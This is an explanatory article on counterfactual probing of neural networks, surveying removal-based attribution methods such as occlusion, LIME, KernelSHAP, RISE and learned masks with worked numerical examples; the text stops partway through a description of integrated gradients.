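# Counterfactual Probing of Neural Networks

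## What is counterfactual probing of a neural network?

Counterfactual probing is a way of studying a trained neural network by changing its input and seeing whether its output changes. The investigator alters part of an input, such as a film review, a photograph or the description of a molecule, and runs the same network again. If the output changes, the altered part influenced it. The name comes from philosophy and psychology, where a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different.

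A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and in a large network they are very hard to work out from the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is a mathematical function that maps an input x to an output f(x). The output can be a probability (0.93 that a review is positive), another quantity (how well a molecule dissolves) or text. Programs that write text usually add a random draw at each word, so the same input can produce different texts.

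A query is one run of the network on one input. Counterfactual probing needs only queries, not access to the network's internals. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that two related methods work on any black box that gives a response to a stimulus.

### An experiment on a film review

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) is a good source of altered reviews. The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and vice versa, without making unnecessary changes. One reviewer had called a scene in a sports movie one of the worst ever and given 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

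Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive, and it gives the first version, the original input, 0.06 (the probabilities here are invented). The experimenter changes only one word, "worst" to "wildest", and runs the classifier again on this counterfactual input. The output is 0.31, so the new word accounts for the rise of 0.25. Next the experimenter puts "worst" back and changes only the rating, from 3 stars to 8. If the output is 0.06 again, the rating has no influence on it when "worst" is in place, even though many human readers would look at the rating first.

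Kaushik and colleagues tested classifiers on many such pairs. An LSTM (an older kind of text network) trained on ordinary reviews classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The difference between these scores means the LSTM must have been right about the original and wrong about the rewrite for at least 23.6% of the reviews. Since it had only two possible outputs, it gave the same output for both versions of those reviews even though the rewrite reversed the meaning. BERT, a larger network with broader prior training, lost less accuracy on the rewrites.

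### Three questions an altered input can answer

Researchers alter inputs for different purposes, and the results are easy to misread if one loses track of the purpose.

**Which units matter?** A unit is the piece of input that the experimenter alters as a whole: a word, a patch of an image, an atom. To find out which units matter, the experimenter removes them, in the simplest case one at a time, and records how far the output moves. The result is an attribution score for each unit:

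score of unit i = f(x) − f(x without unit i)

A network might assign the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If deleting "superb" lowers that probability to 0.40, the word scores 0.50. If deleting "plot" lowers it to 0.89, that word scores 0.01. Something often has to fill the gap left by a deletion, and this filler, called the replacement value, might be a blank, a blur or a plausible substitute. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods, including several of the most widely used, all work by simulating the removal of parts of the input.

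**What is the smallest change that would flip the output?** Here the experimenter starts from the output they want and searches for an input that produces it while staying as close as possible to the original. The answer is a minimal edit, which many papers call a "counterfactual explanation". *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the standard form for a sentiment classifier: removing the word "horrible" changes the sentiment from negative to positive. A bank could likewise tell a refused applicant that the same application with a slightly higher income would have passed. (If the change is so slight that a person would not notice it, the altered input is known as an adversarial example.)

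There is usually more than one minimal edit that will flip an output. Kaushik and colleagues had two crowd workers edit each review, and the places they changed overlapped by about 25% on average, falling from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest. This is indirect evidence, because the workers were reversing a human reader's judgment rather than a network's output. Covert and colleagues make the related complaint that it takes many such edits to show the influence of every part of the input.

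**Does one named factor matter?** An experimenter who suspects that a factor affects a model's output can test it with a controlled pair, two inputs that differ in that factor and are otherwise alike. For gender, a pair could be "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she". If a model scores the two sentences differently, the pronoun made the difference. Researchers now test language models in much the same way. In an example from *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question once with a hint in the prompt and once without it. It answers A with the hint and B without, so the hint changed the answer. Information planted in this way is called a cue. Controlled pairs require few resources and are easy to interpret, but they can only detect influences that somebody thought to test.

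### Why changing an input reveals a cause

One could also try to learn what drives a classifier by observing its outputs. Suppose that, across 10,000 reviews, those containing the word "horror" come out negative more often than the rest. The word might be lowering the output. Or reviewers might dislike horror films and fill their reviews with words like "dull" and "awful", which lower the output while "horror" merely appears alongside them. One can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. Statisticians call this problem confounding. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an article on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA eases Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might predict the improvement from the side effects. But taking a painkiller for the headache would not change the Parkinson's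 symptoms.

An experimenter can determine whether the word "horror" affects the classifier's output on a given review by changing it to "romance", keeping "dull" and "awful", and running the classifier again. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in 1843 as the method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs in the first but not the second, that circumstance is the cause of the effect or a necessary part of the cause.

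The hard part is finding two cases that share everything else. Mill doubted that medicine could do this, because a doctor who gives a patient mercury does not know everything else that is going on in the patient's body. A trained network comes much closer to meeting Mill's requirement, because its weights do not change between queries and the experimenter can list every difference between the two inputs.

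Covert and colleagues point out that removal methods apply Mill's method almost literally, though few of their inventors mention it. Removal methods also match what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines an event away to judge its effect. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* gives the example of people who think they would have caught the train if they hadn't had that drink. People also imagine adding something (going to the review session) or replacing one thing with another (studying instead of playing video games). Probing can likewise delete a word, add a hint, or change "he" to "she".

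Mill's "indispensable part of the cause" may have no effect without the other parts. Deleting "not" from "not good" changes the model's output a great deal, but the same deletion elsewhere may change nothing. The finding therefore holds for this input, and generalizing it requires more queries.

A null result is even weaker evidence. If a review contains both "horrible" and "dreadful", removing either one may not change the output, because the other is enough to produce it. Removing words one at a time would then give both a score near zero, although together they determine the output.

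An edit can also change more than intended. Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, and greying out part of a photograph adds a grey square. The result may be an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, and we may learn little about the network's normal behavior from its output on such an input. This last problem seems to me the most serious, and much of the research on probing is an attempt to deal with it.

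### A claim about the model

Counterfactual probing establishes a fact about the network. Covert and colleagues separate what makes a model behave as it does from what causes the outcome in the real world, which is much harder to determine from observational data. The two can be very different. For example, image classifiers sometimes use the background to recognize the object in front of it. If replacing the beach in a photograph lowers a network's probability for "seagull", the beach was influencing the network, even though it isn't what makes the bird a seagull.

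This is a strength for someone checking a model, because a probe that reported only sensible causes would miss the beach. It becomes a problem when people take the result as advice about the world. Lowering the age on a loan application might flip a credit model's output, but the applicant can't act on that. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* notes that researchers also sometimes confuse what caused an output with what a person could do about it.

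The claim that "horrible" changed the output also does not explain how the network got from the word to the output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which describes an automated system that investigates odd behavior in language models by editing their prompts, defines an explanation as an experimentally testable claim about behavior. This definition expressly excludes the model's internal computation and the training data that produced the behavior.

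### The comparison with neuroscience

People sometimes call this kind of work "AI neuroscience", a loose label for studying trained networks by experiment, as biologists study brains. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* compares trained AI models to a mouse or a fruit fly, since all are complex systems that nobody built to test a theory in neuroscience and whose workings researchers first have to discover. One of the oldest ways to investigate such a system is to vary the stimulus and record the response.

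The closest equivalent of removal in studies of people is "Bubbles", a technique that the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns published in 2001. Researchers hide most of a picture to find out which parts of it a person uses. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) applied the technique to faces in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*. They showed 45 students the same 20 photographs, one neutral and one happy for each of ten people. A third of the students had to name the person, a third to tell male from female, and a third to say whether the face was expressive. On every trial, a grey mask covered the face except where randomly placed, soft-edged holes (the bubbles) showed parts of it at several levels of detail. The researchers set the number of holes so that the students got about 75% of the faces right.

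The researchers then calculated a proportion for each region of the face:

proportion = correct trials in which the region was visible ÷ all trials in which it was visible

A region that made no difference would score about 0.75, and a useful one would score higher. The eyes, mouth and chin stood out for naming the person, and the mouth stood out for identifying expression. For gender, the finest detail mattered only around the eye on the left of the picture. Naming was also the most demanding task, requiring 33 bubbles on average, compared with 20 for gender and 15 for expression.

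Bonnar and colleagues also ran a simple program on the same masked faces. It compared them with stored pictures and did not represent eyes or mouths as features. The program's map of useful regions only partly matched the human maps. So the human maps describe how the students used the photographs, and one could not have derived them from the photographs alone. Likewise, one cannot work out how a network uses its training data from the data alone.

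Brains are hard to study this way because they change during the experiment. In *Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash*, Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns (2004) showed ten people 5,100 partly hidden faces each, over ten sessions. The participants needed 244 bubbles to get 75% right at the start, but only 84 by the end, and they also came to concentrate more on the eyes. Some learning was to be expected because the experiment gave them feedback, but as a result the first and last sessions measured somewhat different observers. The participants also differed from one another, and one made little use of the eyes.

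A network with fixed weights does not improve with practice or get tired. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this among the reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. It adds that researchers can present as many stimuli as they like, return later to exactly the same neurons, and share the identical network with colleagues. Neuroscientists have noticed these advantages too, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that they should try out their own analysis tools on artificial networks. Some of these advantages don't apply to counterfactual probing, because it does not record or alter a network's internal activity, but it does benefit from the freedom to repeat an experiment.

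Language models are the partial exception because they sample each word at random. Their weights are fixed like any other network's, but the same prompt can produce a different text each time. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* illustrates this with GPT-2, an early language model, and a prompt containing the word "horrible". The sentiment of the continuations varied widely, though it was very often strongly negative. An experimenter therefore cannot say that removing "horrible" turns the output from negative to positive, as they could with a classifier. They have to run the prompt many times with and without the word and compare how often each kind of output appears.

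## What do the methods share, and why are there so many?

Researchers have published dozens of probing methods, such as occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE, and usually present each as a complete procedure. Covert and colleagues found that three choices specify any of the 26 removal methods they studied: how to remove units, which behavior of the model to measure, and how to summarize the results. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others.

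### The three choices

Most networks need a complete input, so removing a unit usually means putting a replacement value in its place. Some methods use a fixed value, such as zero. Others average the output over many substitutes taken from real data, or train a second network that accepts incomplete inputs. Covert and colleagues list 14 techniques for removing units.

Experimenters usually measure the model's output for a single input, but they can also measure its error, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls a negative review positive because the review contains the word "superb". Removing "superb" lowers the positive output, so the word gets a positive score if the experimenter measures the output. It also brings the classifier closer to the right answer, so the word gets a negative score if the experimenter measures accuracy. Experimenters can also average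 the error over a whole dataset, but this describes the model in general, not its behavior on any particular review.

An input with d units has 2^d possible combinations of units to keep, which is more than a million for a 20-word review, so the results need summarizing. Some methods give each unit one attribution score, while others return a short list of the most important units.

Five well-known methods make the choices like this:

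| Method | How it removes a unit | What it measures | How it summarizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero (grey, in many image models) | Output for one input | Removes one unit at a time |
| LIME, for images | Replaces it with a fixed value, such as grey | Output for one input | Fits a sum with one weight per unit |
| SHAP | Averages over values drawn from the data | Output for one input | Calculates the Shapley value |
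| RISE | Sets it to zero | Output for one input | Takes the mean output when the unit is present |
| Permutation test | Averages over values drawn from the data | Error over a whole dataset | Removes one unit at a time |

The permutation test, from 2001, is the oldest of the five. It is mostly for tables of data. The experimenter shuffles one column, such as age, among the people in the table and checks how much worse the model's predictions become. Occlusion followed in 2014, and *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) treats it as the start of this kind of research on deep networks.

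### Why methods multiply

Covert and colleagues distinguish 14 ways of removing units, six behaviors and eight summaries, which makes 672 possible combinations. A few of these are no use for neural networks (one removal technique works only on decision trees), but hundreds remain. Published methods use only 21 of the 112 possible pairs of removal technique and summary. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, point out that every unused pair is a viable new method.

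They then filled in some of the empty cells. In the longer version of their work, they tested 80 methods, 68 of them new, on three tasks: predicting people's incomes from census data, recognizing handwritten digits, and classifying breast cancers from gene activity. Of the 25 methods they ran on the digits, only two matched published methods.

Changing a single choice can produce a method with a new name. Occlusion, for example, has a close relative for each of the three choices. Measuring the error instead of the output gives essentially CXPlain, filling the gap with plausible values instead of zeros gives PredDiff, and changing the summary gives RISE. Recognizing these similarities makes the literature much less intimidating, though some of the methods also look less original.

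Researchers also develop new methods to reduce computation. Several summaries require the model's output on every combination of units, and Ivanovs and colleagues describe the resulting combinatorial explosion as the main challenge for this approach. A photograph cut into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 segments, which give about 563 trillion combinations. Researchers have invented many shortcuts, and some have their own names even though they are meant to compute the same quantity. For example, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both get Shapley values without querying every combination.

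New kinds of data also add to the number of methods. Ivanovs and colleagues found that researchers had mostly altered images but had also begun to alter video, text, software code and the inputs of game-playing systems.

The company Euranova has turned this observation into software. Its MUPPET library, which Ferré, Bachchar and colleagues presented in 2025, builds methods out of interchangeable parts. Euranova's *Welcome to MUPPET-XAI documentation!* divides the work into four steps, each with its own module:

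1. The Explorer generates masks, which specify the units to alter.
2. The Perturbator applies the masks to the original input.
3. The Attributor runs the model on each altered input and turns the output into a score.
4. The Aggregator combines these scores into the final explanation, such as a heat map.

The Perturbator corresponds to Covert and colleagues' choice of removal technique, and the last two modules roughly cover the behavior and the summary. The Explorer is the useful addition because it treats which combinations to try as a separate decision. Covert and colleagues treat this partly as a matter of the summary and partly as a computational shortcut.

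MUPPET XAI's *Perturbation-based framework for understanding and interpreting Pytorch models* gives the example of RISE and RELAX. RISE explains how a network classifies an image, and RELAX explains the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image internally. The two methods share three modules, so once RISE was in the library, the programmers only had to write a new Attributor to add RELAX. Euranova also includes a version of RISE for networks that outline objects. It scores each altered image by how much the new outline overlaps the old one.

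### One review, four sets of scores

The choice of summary may look like a technicality, but it can decide whether a word counts for or against a positive verdict. Take the three-word review "Not bad, fun" and a classifier that gives positive reviews a score above zero and negative reviews a score below zero. The experimenter removes words in every possible combination and runs the classifier on what is left. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

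| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| bad | −4 |
| fun | 2 |
| not, bad | 1 |
| not, fun | −2 |
| bad, fun | −2 |
| not, bad, fun | 3 |

This table shows how the classifier responds to every possible removal from this review. Every summary below uses some or all of these eight numbers. Here, v(S) is the score when the experimenter keeps the set of words S.

Occlusion summarizes a word's effect as the drop in score when only that word is removed from the full review. Without "bad", the review reads "not fun" and the score falls from 3 to −2, so "bad" gets 3 − (−2) = 5. The same calculation gives 5 for "not" and 2 for "fun".

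One can also start with no words and add a single one. This gives scores of 0 for "not", −4 for "bad" and 2 for "fun", so "bad" moves from joint first to last.

The Shapley value is a compromise between these extremes. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a solution to the game theory problem of dividing a joint profit fairly among people who worked together. Here the words are the workers and the score of 3 is the profit. The method starts with an empty review, adds the words one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in score. A word's credit depends on which words are already there, so the method repeats this for all six possible orders and averages each word's credits.

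| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" | Credit to "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, fun | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| not, fun, bad | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| bad, not, fun | 5 | −4 | 2 |
| bad, fun, not | 5 | −4 | 2 |
| fun, not, bad | −4 | 5 | 2 |
| fun, bad, not | 5 | −4 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | −1 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.83 | −0.17 | 1.33 |

In the first row, for example, "not" comes first and leaves the score at 0. "Bad" then raises it to 1, and "fun" raises it to 3.

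Listing all the orders gets tedious for longer inputs, and many orders repeat the same step. "Bad" arrives first in two of the six orders and last in another two. It arrives second after "not" in one order and second after "fun" in one. The four distinct steps therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6:

Shapley value of "bad" = 1/3 × (−4) + 1/3 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−4) = −1/6

The general formula for unit i, in an input with d units, is:

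Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where w(S) = 1 ÷ (d × the number of sets that have the same size as S and leave out i)

RISE's summary is the mean score over all combinations that include the word. For "bad" that is (−4 + 1 − 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5. (RISE itself estimates this mean from a random sample of combinations.) Here are all four summaries together:

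| Summary | not | bad | fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one word | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Keep one word alone | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | −0.17 | 1.33 |
| Mean score when present | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

"Bad" is strongly positive in the first row and strongly negative in the second because its effect depends on "not". When "not" is present, adding "bad" turns a useless or damaging "not" into the compliment "not bad", and the score rises by 1 or 5. When "not" is missing, "bad" is an insult and lowers the score by 4. Both results are correct, because removing "bad" from the full review measures its effect with "not" present, while keeping only "bad" measures its effect without "not".

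The Shapley value averages over both situations, so the large effects nearly cancel. The word "bad" changed the score by at least 1 in each of the six orders, but its Shapley value is only −0.17, which is easy to misread as meaning that the word hardly matters.

In RISE, a word that the classifier ignored completely would score −0.25, the mean over all eight combinations, rather than zero. Subtracting the classifier's mean score when the word is absent corrects this, so that zero means "no effect". The results are 1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and 1 for "fun". These are Banzhaf values, another quantity from game theory. Covert and colleagues note that RISE's inventors arrived at something very close to the Banzhaf value without having it in mind.

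When a method returns a list of words as its summary, allowing a longer list can remove a word that was in the shorter one. If the list may contain only one word, the highest-scoring choice is "fun", with a score of 2. If it may contain two, the best choice is "not" and "bad", with a score of 1.

### Is one summary the right one?

Covert and colleagues favor the Shapley value because of its mathematical properties. The values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full input and the empty one, in this case 1.83 − 0.17 + 1.33 = 3, allowing for rounding. The scores from removing one word add up to 12, which is hard to interpret as a total divided among the words. A unit that never makes a difference gets a Shapley value of zero, and two units that always make the same difference get equal values. Adding two models' outputs together also adds their Shapley values.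 No other way of assigning scores has all four properties.

That is a good argument if the aim is to divide up the output. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know what would happen if they deleted "bad" from this review, since the answer is 5. Covert and colleagues themselves say that whether the Shapley or Banzhaf value is better may depend on the use. They also cite a user study in which people found SHAP's charts harder to understand than simpler explanations.

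The choice of formula matters less when the formulas draw on a broad mix of combinations. In the example, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and RISE's mean all put "not" first, "fun" second and "bad" third. The two summaries that change a single word give orders that differ from this one and from each other.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024) provide evidence of something similar in real image classifiers. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, they took several image methods apart and tested over 300 recombinations on three networks and 1,000 photographs. To grade an explanation, they gradually covered each photograph, once starting with the pixels the explanation ranked lowest and once with those it ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output should stay much higher when the lowest-ranked pixels are covered first, so they used the difference between the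 two average outputs as the grade.

The formulas from LIME, SHAP, RISE and PredDiff got average grades between 24.0% and 25.8% when applied to thousands of randomly altered versions of each photograph. When the researchers removed one segment at a time, every formula got 13.3%, and when they kept one segment at a time, every formula got 14.9%. So the choice of altered images affected the grades much more than the choice of formula did.

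This does not hold when there are few queries. With only 50 random images, LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8% while RISE scored 16.0%, probably because LIME and SHAP were fitting about 50 unknown numbers to 50 results. A study comparing "LIME" with "RISE" as complete packages may therefore largely be comparing how they cut up and sample the image, which is why Pihlgren and Främling question such comparisons.

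### What the framework leaves out

The framework covers only removal, so it leaves out minimal edits. Deletion sometimes flips the output, as when dropping either "not" or "bad" from "Not bad, fun" makes the score negative. But an edit can also replace "fun" with "dull", which inserts a specific new value instead of removing information. Covert and colleagues call this a different form of counterfactual reasoning.

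Controlled pairs do not fit either. An experimenter who changes "he" to "she" compares two complete sentences, both with a pronoun, to test whether the difference between the two words matters. A removal score for the pronoun would not show this, because a model might rely heavily on the presence of a pronoun and still treat "he" and "she" exactly alike.

### The dispute over the word "counterfactual"

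Researchers disagree about which of these methods should be called counterfactual. Ivanovs and colleagues avoid the problem by using the term "perturbation-based methods", which covers any alteration of the input. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses "counterfactual" almost as broadly. It sorts methods into three levels borrowed from the study of causality (association, intervention and counterfactual) and puts perturbation on the counterfactual level. The sorting is not entirely consistent, since it puts a method that estimates Shapley values under association.

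Other authors reserve the word "counterfactual" for minimal edits. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) says that perturbation and counterfactual methods both vary the input, but it restricts counterfactual examples to the smallest modification that changes the prediction. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) likewise says that the output must change and that the change to the input should be as easy as possible to carry out in the real world.

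This narrower usage goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed using minimal edits to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. These explanations were meant to give people just enough information to alter a decision, without requiring them to understand the model. The paper's definition also covers adversarial examples, which it calls "a counterfactual by a different name".

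The boundary between counterfactual methods and removal methods is blurry. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists an image method called FIDO among its counterfactual methods, while Covert and colleagues count a version of FIDO among their 26 removal methods. Both descriptions are reasonable because FIDO searches for a small set of important pixels and fills in the rest of the image with generated content.

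Even researchers who require the output to change mean different things by this. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that there is no single definition and sets out several conditions that an explanation might have to meet. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that an income of $50,000 would have changed the decision. This could mean only that the bank's model would approve this applicant with that income and everything else unchanged, or, much more strongly, that it would approve anyone with that income.

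Statisticians working in causal inference use "counterfactual" in yet another sense, typically for an outcome that nobody can observe, such as how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) contrasts this with explainable AI, where the predictive model is given and the researcher modifies the data. Someone probing a network can observe the other outcome by running the network again.

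The choice of definition affects what researchers record. Suppose an experimenter changes "he" to "she" and the output stays the same. Under the broad definition, this is a counterfactual test with a negative result, which is reassuring if the model is supposed to ignore gender. Under the narrow definition, the new sentence is not a counterfactual, so a collection of counterfactuals would leave it out.

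## How do many altered inputs become a score for each part?

An experimenter can run a model on all eight combinations of words in "Not bad, fun", but not on every combination of patches in a photograph. Practical algorithms therefore run the model on a small selection of altered inputs and work out the attribution scores from the outputs.

### Occlusion

The simplest algorithm covers one part of an image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was recognizing the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. Their method, which they formally published in 2014, has three steps:

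1. Run the network on the original photograph and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover a square of the photograph with grey and run the network again.
3. Move the square and repeat until it has passed over the whole photograph.

The score for each position of the square is the loss of probability when the square is there.

One of the photographs showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

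The number of queries depends on how far the square moves each time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) moved a square 64 pixels wide across photographs 224 pixels wide, 8 pixels at a time. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 queries, if the square stays inside the photograph. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used a coarser version with 49 queries.

Occlusion involves no randomness, so a second run gives the same map. But it removes only one square at a time, so it can miss the importance of two Pomeranians in a photograph, because removing one leaves the other visible. Removing single words can miss "horrible" and "dreadful" in the same way. A square that is too small may also leave enough of a single dog in view for the network to recognize it.

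### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes several units at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple sum in the neighborhood of one input. LIME estimates that sum:

1. Divide the input into units, such as words or "superpixels" (patches of similar neighboring pixels).
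2. Choose at random how many units to keep and which ones, and remove the rest.
3. Run the model on the altered input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N altered inputs.
5. Fit a sum that predicts the model's output from the units that are present, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original.

The sum has the form g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where z_i is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted number w_i is the attribution score of unit i. LIME chooses these numbers to minimize:

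[sum over altered inputs z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²] + Ω(g)

where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

The squared term is the error of the sum on one altered input, and the distance kernel π(z) sets how much that error counts. D is the altered input's distance from the original input x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls as D grows. For a review of ten different words, with cosine distance and σ = 0.25, an altered review has a weight of 0.96 if it lacks one word, 0.25 if it lacks five and 0.0006 if it lacks nine.

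Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. It is zero if the sum uses at most K units and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K units would take too long, so LIME selects K units with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the final scores using only those units.

The width σ looks like a detail, but it can change the answer completely. These are the scores from fitting a sum to the invented outputs for "Not bad, fun", with no limit on the number of words:

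| Combinations that count | not | bad | fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full review and those missing one word | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| All eight, equally | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A very narrow kernel gives the same scores as removing one word at a time, and a very wide one gives the Banzhaf values. The score for "bad" changes sign at some width in between.

LIME was slow when it was new, though the timings from then are now only of historical interest. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds for 5,000 samples when they explained a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) on a laptop, but about ten minutes per image with Inception, Google's image classifier.

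Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to one of their text classifiers, which told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that on one post the classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. The choice of units limits what LIME can find, though. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches cannot explain that label, because no patch is responsible for it.

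### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's inventors had chosen its kernel by intuition. They kept the regression, dropped the limit on the number of units, and worked out which weights would make the fitted scores equal the Shapley values. For a set S that keeps some but not all of d units, the weight is:

weight of S = (d − 1) ÷ [(number of sets of the same size as S) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

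Here |S| is the number of units in S. The formula gives the empty input and the full input infinite weight, so the sum must match the model exactly on both. The scores therefore always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on these two inputs.

One can check the result by hand on "Not bad, fun". With three words, the six remaining combinations all have the same weight, 1/3. Call the scores for "not", "bad" and "fun" a, b and c. They must add up to 3, the output for the full review. The combination "not" alone has an output of 0, which pulls a toward 0. The combination "bad, fun" has an output of −2, which pulls b + c toward −2. Since b + c is 3 − a, this pulls a toward 5.

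Each word therefore has two targets: 0 and 5 for "not", −4 and 5 for "bad", and 2 and 2 for "fun". The best compromises would be the midpoints, 2.5, 0.5 and 2, but these add up to 5 instead of 3. Subtracting 2/3 from each gives 1.83, −0.17 and 1.33, the same Shapley values as averaging over all six orders.

With more units, the weights are no longer equal. LIME's kernel gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, while KernelSHAP's gives more weight to both nearly complete and nearly empty ones. KernelSHAP draws its random sets of kept patches in proportion to these weights, so with 49 patches, it draws sets of exactly one patch 12.5 times as often as sets of 24.

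An exact answer still requires all 2^d combinations, but the regression uses a sample of them efficiently. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) points out that older estimates of Shapley values took a separate sample for each unit, whereas every query in KernelSHAP helps to estimate every score. Current software works similarly. For example, the *shapr* (2025) package always includes the empty and full sets and samples the others. But if the method fills gaps by averaging over many substitutes, each combination takes many queries.

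### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) replaces the regression with an average. Petsiuk and colleagues generate each altered image as follows:

1. Make a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, blending neighboring cells so that the mask has soft edges.
3. Cut out a piece the size of the photograph at a random position.
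4. Multiply the photograph by this mask, so that hidden regions go dark, and run the network.

The score of a pixel is the average output, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

score of pixel p = [sum over masks of output × visibility of p] ÷ [N × average visibility]

The coarse grid helps because hiding pixels independently would create a vast number of possible masks and could produce speckled images that cause strange outputs from the network. The random cut shifts the cell edges from mask to mask, so the final map is finer than 7 × 7.

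Petsiuk and colleagues used the method on a photograph of sheep in which a network had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, which they acknowledge is a lot of computation.

### Learned masks

Instead of averaging over thousands of random masks, one can search for a single good one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose deletion makes the network fail to recognize the object. Their mask has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, and they choose the values to minimize:

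λ × (total amount deleted) + f(x with that region blurred)

The number λ sets the penalty for deleting a pixel. A "preservation" version searches for the smallest region that is enough for the network to recognize the object.

The search uses gradients, which list how fast the output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. Software can calculate the whole list with one backward pass through the network, but this requires access to the network's internals, which queries alone don't provide. Fong and Vedaldi start from a rough circular mask, adjust all its values slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat this 300 times.

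This method can find two dogs where occlusion would miss both, because the mask can delete several regions together. But an unconstrained mask can also change the network's output without hiding the object. In one photograph, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup but left the cup visible. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi responded by using a coarse mask, penalizing abrupt changes between neighboring mask values, and shifting the photograph randomly by a few pixels at every step. These measures make the result smoother, but they also build in the assumption that important regions are smooth.

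The penalty weight λ is also a problem, because different values give different masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by finding the best mask of a fixed area, then searching for the smallest area whose best mask still produces a chosen output.

A mask describes a region as a whole, and its values are not shares of the output. But anyone can test a mask directly by applying it. Fong and Vedaldi did a similar check on an image of a truck whose rear bumper another method had marked as important. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

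### Integrated gradients

A gradient alone can fail as an attribution score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output isn't 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along the way from a blank input to the real one:

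1. Choose a blank input x′, such as a black image.
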